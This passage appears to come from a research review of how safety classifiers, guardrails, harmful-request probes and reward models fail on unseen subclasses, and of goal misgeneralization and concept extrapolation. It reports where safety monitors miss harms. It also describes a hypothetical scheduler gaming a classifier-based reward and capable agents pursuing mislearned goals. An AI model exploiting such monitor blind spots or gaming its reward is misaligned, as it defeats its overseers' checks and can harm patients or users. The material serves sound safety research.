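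Later classifiers still perform unevenly across topics. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports results for Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier for language models, on 7,838 texts. Its F1 was 89.6% for texts about religion and 78.3% for texts about sexuality. It missed 15% of the hateful texts about religion and 27% of those about sexuality, and 5% of its flags on religion were wrong, compared with 16% on sexuality. An imbalance in the classifier's training data might explain the gap, but the texts about sexuality may also have been harder to classify. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) controls for differences in difficulty between texts by changing only the group named in a sentence, and finds that language models do not measure hate speech in the same way for every group.

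Researchers have to control the training data to test a classifier on a group it has not seen. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) did so by training classifiers on hate speech against one identity and testing them on hate speech against others. It took equal amounts from four datasets for each identity, so that differences between the datasets would not be mistaken for differences between the groups. Hate speech can also contain unfamiliar threats and insults. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tests these separately from unfamiliar targets, because a classifier might handle one but not the other.

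### Removing a kind of harm from training

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests LEG, a classifier that labels chatbot requests as safe or unsafe and highlights the words behind its answer. The researchers removed all examples of four randomly chosen risk topics from the training set and compared the result with training on the full set. The table gives F1 on each topic.

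| Topic | Included in training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |

The classifier lost almost nothing on three of the four held-out topics, whereas most of the image classes had large seen-unseen gaps. But some topics closely related to the missing ones remained in training. When disinformation was held out, for example, the classifier still had examples of a separate topic about causing material harm through misinformation. A request to copy a novel has less in common with the other topics and may contain no alarming words.

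The topics apply only to unsafe requests. If each topic's test set contains only unsafe requests, precision is automatically 100%, and the copyright scores correspond to a recall of 77% with training and 45% without. A chatbot relying on the second classifier would then let through more than half of the copyright requests. Catching 24 and 14 of 31 requests would produce these recall figures, so the test set may be small.

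Commercial guardrails (classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs) also perform better on some subjects than others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight domains, using safety policies specific to each. Performance varied greatly between domains but was fairly consistent across the subdomains of each. Bedrock Guardrail's F1 scores, for instance, ranged from 28.3% to 80.2%. Without access to the training data, outsiders can't tell which of these domains were new to a guardrail.

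A classifier's accuracy can fall much further when it is tested on a different dataset than when one topic is held out of training. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests from the internal activations of Gemma 3 models. The probes were about 99% accurate on requests from the datasets they had trained on, but recognised only 0% to 34% of the requests in two other harmful datasets. The worst probe flagged 10% of a set of ordinary instructions, but only 1.2% of the requests in one harmful dataset and none in the other. The datasets also differ in wording and format, so these failures can't be attributed to new kinds of harm alone. They suggest that the probes had learned features of particular datasets instead of harmfulness.

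Training a separate probe for each kind of harm does not reliably detect harmful requests from a new dataset. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) combined such probes by taking the highest score from any of them, and tested this on 100 harmful requests from a new dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, the combined probes did well on activations from the middle layers but worse on those from the first and last. With Qwen2 7B, they did much worse overall and tended to classify harmful requests as safe.

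### Harmless content that resembles a known harm

With Llama, the combined probes rarely flagged harmless text, but the harmless examples were school math problems, which look nothing like harmful requests. XSTest is a harder test because its harmless requests contain words usually associated with harm, such as "kill" in a question about how to stop a running Python program.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on the training data. The larger version of LEG wrongly flagged 22.0% of the harmless XSTest requests after training on one safety dataset, 11.2% after another and 1.6% after WildGuardMix, the dataset used for the held-out topics. Good results on new harms therefore need not come from flagging everything suspicious, although the researchers did not run XSTest on the version trained with topics removed.

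A classifier used in a new setting can both miss harmful content and flag harmless content. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested Llama Guard 4 on posts from the social network Bluesky. Using the categories it had trained on, it caught only 53% of the harmful posts in a sample that Bluesky had already moderated. It also flagged 15% of the posts from verified news organisations, universities and similar accounts, though the researchers considered none of these posts harmful. Meta had built Llama Guard 4 from a general model, which caught 96% and flagged 2% when given Bluesky's policy. Part of the difference comes from the two sets of rules, because a post can violate Llama Guard's categories without violating Bluesky's.

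### Reward models on other kinds of request

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from comparisons in which people or another model preferred one response to another, so its coarse label is "preferred". The subclasses are kinds of request, such as mathematics problems or creative writing.

Training a reward model to judge responses to some kinds of request seems to help little with judging responses to others. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained reward models in three specialist domains and tested them on general chat, where random guessing scores 50%. The original model scored 59.4%. Ordinary training on a mixture of the three domains lowered this to 58.1%, and the paper's own method raised it to 61.0%. On creative writing, that method scored 5.3 points higher than ordinary training in one test and 2.8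 points lower in another. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) concludes that existing reward models generalize poorly. It cites an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones, so accuracy can fall even on familiar kinds of request if the responses look different.

Preference training can also fail on kinds of request that are rare in the training data rather than absent from it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined a language model trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Physical harm made up 12.2% of the training requests, and the model responded harmfully to test requests of this kind 8.3% of the time. Economic harm made up 3.4% of the training requests, and the model responded harmfully 32.6% of the time. Training in stages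 reduced these rates to 1.9% and 8.2%, but a gap remained. Rarity is a plausible cause, though economic harm may also be harder to recognise.

### Giving the model a definition

A prompt can give a language model a definition of the category along with the content to classify. One version of the prompt in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* defines hate speech as abuse targeted at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it, and then lists the characteristics that define such groups. This definition covers abuse of disabled people even if every example the developer has collected concerns religion. But if the list omits a characteristic, the definition excludes abuse of groups defined by it, however similar that abuse is to the kinds it covers.

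Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, trained a small model to answer questions such as "Does this content promote violence?" about a text or image. They tested it on 52 categories designed separately from the training ones. Each question came with texts that matched it and texts containing a related but different harm, such as kidnapping when the question was about physical violence. The error rates in the last column are approximations calculated from the reported scores.

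| Training | F1 | Matching texts missed | Neighbouring harms wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety data | 61.1% | 54% | about 9% |
| With added contrasting pairs | 84.4% | 5% | about 50% |
| Several trained versions merged | 88.7% | 14% | about 13% |

Each contrasting pair consists of two questions about the same text, one about the harm it contains and one about a neighbouring harm. The pairs were meant to teach finer distinctions, but at first they mainly made the model answer "yes" more often. Answering "yes" every time would have given an F1 of about 77%. The merged model missed more matching texts than this earlier version but made far fewer false matches. It was the only one of the three models to keep both error rates below 15%, which is better evidence that its answers depended on the question.

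On the final test, the merged model scored 91.3%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a larger model that reasons about the policy before answering, scored 94.1%. These are good results for new categories, but ten of the twelve broad category groups had a rough counterpart in training, so the test mostly measures how well a model can redraw the boundaries between familiar harms.

*SafeVision* (2025) comes closer to testing unseen kinds of content. It tested an image guardrail on eight categories missing from its training data, including gambling, alcohol and cults. Given written policies and four examples described in text, the guardrail performed about as well as general vision-language models and much better than other specialised guardrails. Because it received both policies and examples, the result does not show which of them accounted for its performance.

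A definition may also fail to override what a model learned from examples. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, labelled the same 62 pairs of images under five policies, from one that permits everything to one that bans even kissing. Fine-tuning a model on the strictest policy raised its F1 under that policy from 70.3% to 84.4%, but lowered its accuracy under the most permissive policy from 47.5% to 40.7%, even though the prompt included the permissive policy. Fine-tuning on the most permissive policy, where every training label was "safe", produced a model that classified every image as safe.

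Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct judgements instead of having the model copy example answers, reduced performance less. A model trained this way on an existing safety dataset still averaged 45.6% across the five policies, below the general model's 48.7%. Training on edited pairs of safe and unsafe images raised the average only to 49.4%.

A model may recognise that content is harmful but assign a new kind of harm to an existing category. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, removed half of the harm categories from the list in the prompt and asked models whether unsafe content fitted any that remained. Two general models often assigned content from the removed categories to one of the remaining ones, and their F1 for detecting the missing categories ranged from 15% to 57%. A model trained for this task scored 57% to 68%. This error makes no difference if a platform removes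 everything harmful, but it matters if the platform suspends people for fraud and directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. The test removed categories only from the prompt, so the models may well have seen those harms in training.

### Definitions compared with examples

Majumdar and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. They gave the models either Bluesky's policy, which is about 3,000 words, or ten moderated posts for each label and ten safe ones. The best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. For Gemma 4, the examples raised recall from 0.67 to 0.92 but lowered precision from 0.42 to 0.31, so it missed fewer harmful posts but flagged more harmless ones. Only 2.7% of the posts were harmful, so recall was measured on fewer than 30 posts.

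With short label descriptions, the models flagged too much. Adding the detailed rules, which include exceptions, roughly halved the flagging. Among the examples, typical posts for each label worked best. Posts chosen for their similarity to the one under review worked worse, again because the models flagged too much.

Some remaining errors may be disagreements about what the policy means. On posts that Gemma 4 labeled rude and another model labeled safe, two of the researchers agreed on which label was better only 40% of the time.

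Other comparisons do not give a consistent winner:

- *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) had a language model research and draft a fuller policy. This did better than short definitions or examples in all five domains tested, raising average F1 over the short definitions from 0.752 to 0.792 with one model and from 0.810 to 0.831 with another.
- *WebGuard* (2025) favours examples. A model fine-tuned to judge the risk of actions on websites averaged 80.4% accuracy across four tests of generalization, compared with 57.5% for the best general model without such training.
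- *UniGuard* (2026) added written policies to a guardrail's training. Its score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on a test with policies from the same domain, but only slightly on two others.

The amount of labelled data probably explains part of the disagreement. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that training a model to reason from supplied policies raised the share of texts it judged correctly under every policy from 32.5% to 46.3%, but acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-based model when developers have too few examples to train a classifier for each risk. A new kind of harm is the extreme case, because it has no examples.

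That is a reason to expect definitions to work better on new kinds of harm. An experiment could test this by holding out one kind of harm and giving one model a definition and another only examples of the remaining kinds, but none of these comparisons does that. The copyright requests would suit such an experiment if the definition did not mention copyright. If it did, its author would already have decided that the value applies to copyright, and the test would show only whether the model can follow that decision.

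## Whether a subclass failure is a failure of goal or of capability

When a guardrail lets through a new kind of harmful request, it may be unable to recognise the harm, or it may have learned to detect something else, such as alarming words. Research on AI agents divides such failures into capability misgeneralization, in which a system no longer acts competently in a new situation, and goal misgeneralization, in which it still acts competently but towards a goal its designers did not intend.

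### Definitions from research on agents

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

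Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in a new situation combined with goal-directed behaviour. To decide whether behaviour is goal-directed, they compare two explanations of the path τ that a system takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first explanation treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward R, and the second treats it as a device d that follows a fixed rule. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward or device. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old location was an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

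*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system. A system is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well is quick compared with training it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system is capable of the intended task in the new situation but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. The system need not represent that goal internally or want anything.

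In one example, a program learns a customer's taste in flights by giving weights to price, number of stops and night travel. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but 1, −5 and 2 also explain the customer's past choices. A program that learned the second set would prefer expensive night flights. Changing the weights would correct this, so the program is capable of booking the right flights. But no weights could make it choose flights by legroom, because it has no information about legroom.

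*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two objectives that require the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere. It proves that if a training method may produce any capable agent that does well in training, it may produce one that follows the wrong objective. The proof does not establish how likely this is. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies that question experimentally, with over 100 training pipelines and over 250 new environments for each. It aims to predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how developers trained it.

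The term "goal misgeneralization" is also used more loosely now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data, which an incompetent system could also do. Langosco and colleagues' example of a capability failure is an agent that gets stuck, but *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses "goal misgeneralization" for an agent that gets stuck when the goal or the lava in its environment moves. That agent's policy was a decision tree, however, so the researchers could read its rule and see the problem before testing it.

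### Why a classifier is hard to place

A classifier gives one answer per image, so it produces no sequence of actions that could reveal a plan. If a model responds to chest drains, its behaviour fits an agent rewarded for finding drains and a device with a fixed response to them equally well. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that failures of goal and capability are difficult to separate in supervised learning (training on labelled examples), and their definition of goal misgeneralization covers only agents.

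Shah and colleagues apply their definition of goal misgeneralisation to classifiers. For instance, they interpret a skin-lesion model that responded to rulers in the photographs as having the goal of detecting rulers and the capability of "image feature detection". That description of its capability is generous, because a model that can find a ruler may still be unable to recognise a tumour.

Four observable signs can help to tell the failures apart:

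1. **The errors follow a consistent alternative rule.** The model is then competent at something, which suggests a goal failure.
2. **The representation contains the information needed for the right answer.** If it does not, the failure is one of capability.
3. **Changing only the output layer repairs the failure.** This is the nearest equivalent to quick tuning in Shah and colleagues' definition.
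4. **The training data could not have told the two rules apart.** The model may then have had the necessary skills and learned the wrong rule.

No single sign settles whether a failure is one of goal or of capability. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a game where shields were useful only while monsters were present. Training included the information needed to learn this, but in longer games the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. A goal can therefore misgeneralize even when the training data distinguish the intended rule from the wrong one. A model may also lack information because it learned the wrong rule, since one that relies on chest drains might learn to ignore other information about the lung.

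| | Chest drains | BREEDS | Subtle hip fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass in training? | Yes, unlabelled | No | Yes, unlabelled |
| Alternative rule | Largely fits | None identified | None apparent |
| Information in the representation | Some | Most | Some |
| Repair by a new output layer | Untested | Partial | Untested |
| Could training data separate the rules? | Probably | No | No rival rule to separate |

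### Three cases

The chest-drain model comes closest to goal misgeneralization, because many of its errors fit the rule "flag treated lungs". But it probably combined the drain with real signs of disease, since it separated undrained cases from healthy lungs with an AUC of 0.77. A model that detected only drains would rank the undrained cases no higher, giving an AUC of about 0.5. Franklin and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call the model a chest-drain detector whose classification is useless.

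The strongest evidence for a goal failure comes from other models. Foundation models showed the same gap on cases of similar size, and a commercial program trained with drain labels did well without drains, so undrained cases are not too hard for networks in general. But the original network's representation may still have lacked the information needed to detect them. The clustering by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shows only that the network encoded drains. Retraining its output layer on balanced data would be more informative, but they did not report doing this. It would also help to measure how often the network flags scans with a drain but no pneumothorax.

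The best argument for a capability failure is that the model may have learned the drain rule because the intended rule was harder to learn. A fifth of the positive test scans had no drain. If the training scans were similar, the model learned the drain rule despite many examples that contradicted it, whereas in CoinRun a small share of such examples was enough for a large improvement. The difference may be that a coin looks the same anywhere in a level, while an untreated pneumothorax can be hard to see.

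The evidence from BREEDS is mixed. Retraining the output layer closed more than half of ResNet-50's accuracy gap on every task, so most of the necessary information was already in the representation. The training data was also consistent with a definition of "dog" that covers bloodhounds and Pekinese but excludes papillons. Both facts favour a goal failure. However, the researchers did not identify an alternative rule behind the errors, and the drop in accuracy varied so much between superclasses that one simple rule is unlikely to explain it.

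The strongest argument for a capability failure on BREEDS is that the new layer had to learn from labelled papillons, and those labels supplied information the network lacked, that papillons are dogs. Shah and colleagues allow tuning on a small amount of data, but this experiment used all the training photographs of the held-out subclasses, so it does not show that the network was capable in their sense.

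The network's failures on subtle hip fractures look mostly like failures of capability. Its sensitivity was 0.996 on severely displaced fractures, 1.000 on moderately displaced ones and 0.983 on mildly displaced ones, and it was lowest on fractures marked as subtle. The errors seem to depend on how visible the fracture is, so there is no need to suppose that the network learned a different rule.

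The argument for a goal failure here is based on the threshold. With a different threshold, the same network could catch every cervical fracture, another subclass on which it had done badly, while wrongly flagging half of the unaffected hips. Its misses therefore partly reflected how the developers had balanced misses against false alarms. But a more capable model would not have to raise so many false alarms to catch those fractures.

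There is also a good argument that this question has no answer for a classifier. Any set of errors is consistent with some goal, because one can always describe the model's goal as giving exactly the answers it gives. Shah and colleagues exclude such descriptions by requiring a non-trivial task, but deciding what is non-trivial takes judgement.

Even an agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent consisted of an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall. Even if there is no answer to whether a failure is one of goal or capability, the four signs help a developer choose between collecting more data, retraining the output layer and retraining the whole network.

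### From wrong labels to wrong values

A classifier may supply the reward for a system that plans, even though it does not plan itself. Suppose a program schedules X-rays and earns a reward for every scan that the chest-drain model labels "pneumothorax". It could earn more by repeatedly scanning patients who already have drains. The scheduler would be doing what its reward specifies, which Shah and colleagues would call specification gaming. But if we treat the classifier and scheduler as one system, that system would be competently pursuing a target that the classifier had mislearned from its training labels. Langosco and colleagues warn that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas incompetence causes only accidents.

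Suppose a system assigns a different value to each of the 17 superclasses in Living-17, so that confusing any two of them produces a wrong value. With ResNet-50 as its classifier, it would assign the correct value to 56.8% of images from unseen subclasses while reporting an average confidence of 84.4%. These figures are for images drawn at random from the test set. They may not apply to a system that searches for high-scoring inputs, because it will encounter a different selection of images.

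Franklin and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to break down once people use it for control. Choosing the candidates with the highest scores selects for true value, but also for errors that inflate the score. Suppose half of the candidates come from familiar subclasses and half from new ones. In both halves, true value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score adds an independent, bell-shaped error with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar candidates and 2 for new ones. The standard deviations of the scores are then

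familiar: √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12  and  new: √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.24

The average error is zero in both halves, so random sampling reveals no bias. But scores above 4 are about 200 times as common among the new candidates. At a score of exactly 4, the average true value is 4 × 1/1.25 = 3.2 for a familiar candidate and 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 for a new one. A search for high scores would therefore return almost entirely candidates from new subclasses, where the scores are least reliable.

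Su and colleagues did not test such a search, but their results suggest that mild selection would still help. On unseen subclasses, correct answers still tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so acting only on the more confident labels should improve accuracy, though less than on seen subclasses. The researchers also measured the error rate as a system answered more cases, starting with the most confident, and averaged those rates. Across their tests, this average was 2.3 to 18 times as high on unseen subclasses as on seen ones.

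Search is riskier when few candidates belong to the category. Suppose a system looks for dogs among 101,000 animals, of which 1,000 are dogs of new breeds. Its classifier labels half of these dogs and 1% of the other animals as "dog". It labels about 98.5% of the animals correctly, but only 500 of the 1,500 it selects are dogs. The risk is also greater if the system can create its own inputs, because it can produce images that score highly without resembling any real dog.

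### Ontological crises and concept extrapolation

An agent can also face new cases because its own model of the world changes. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects. De Blanc's map from the new model back to the old one gives probabilities, so the value of a new state s is an average over the old states o:

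new value(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U(o)

In de Blanc's corridor example, the map split the new middle position about equally between the second and third of the four old ones. An agent that had valued the old second position at 1 and the others at 0 would value the new middle at about 0.5. De Blanc tested only this corridor and used the best of ten runs. He describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

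Franklin and colleagues describe a broader problem, model splintering, in which features that used to occur together stop doing so and a concept based on them no longer applies cleanly. Any value that depends on the concept splinters too. As a remedy, they propose concept extrapolation, which extends the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a proprietary algorithm for this, called ACE, in *CoinRun*. ACE explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and produced two candidate goals that corresponded to getting the coin and going right. A person then chose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training with the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 55.50% for a simple policy of moving and jumping to the right.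 Without the person's choice, an agent that pursued the average of both goals reached 65.42%.

This is a clear improvement, but Armstrong and colleagues' claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge is too strong. The best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the person's choice supplied information that was missing from training. ACE also needed unlabelled examples of the new situation, so it might help with a hidden subclass that is already in the data. A developer without any photographs of Dalmatians could not use it to extend "dog" to them.

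In the podcast interview *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong explains the role of unlabelled data with an example. Suppose every training image shows a digit twice, one copy above the other. A classifier could use the top digit, the bottom digit or any single curve. If the system then sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it can tell that the top and bottom digits can differ, and it should consider both as possible meanings of the label.

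The host, Daniel Filan, objected that any new feature allows opposite extrapolations. A person who has always wanted a high bank balance might want a low one after some future date, and their past behaviour fits both. Averaging the two would leave the system indifferent. Armstrong replied that a method should largely ignore such reversals unless something in the person's preferences or behaviour hints at them. He also said that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must work or must fail. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) supports part of the objection by proving, for one class of models, that agreement on observed attributes extends to new ones only under assumptions that connect the two.

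Classifiers have the same basic problem, because their training data allow several ways to extend a label, and any value attached to the label extends with it. But de Blanc's agent changes its own model of the world, whereas a classifier shown a Dalmatian keeps its weights and the list of labels its developers fixed in advance, so nothing inside it prompts anyone to reconsider the value. People also usually agree on the correct label for a Dalmatian, while de Blanc could judge his translated goal only by intuition.

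A crisis can still arise in the larger system. Suppose the delivery robot's planner learns to distinguish guide dogs from other dogs, but its rule is still to keep two metres away from anything labelled "dog". Its model of the world now includes a distinction that the rule lacks. Applying the old distance to guide dogs is one way to translate the rule into the new model, but someone has to decide whether it is the right one.
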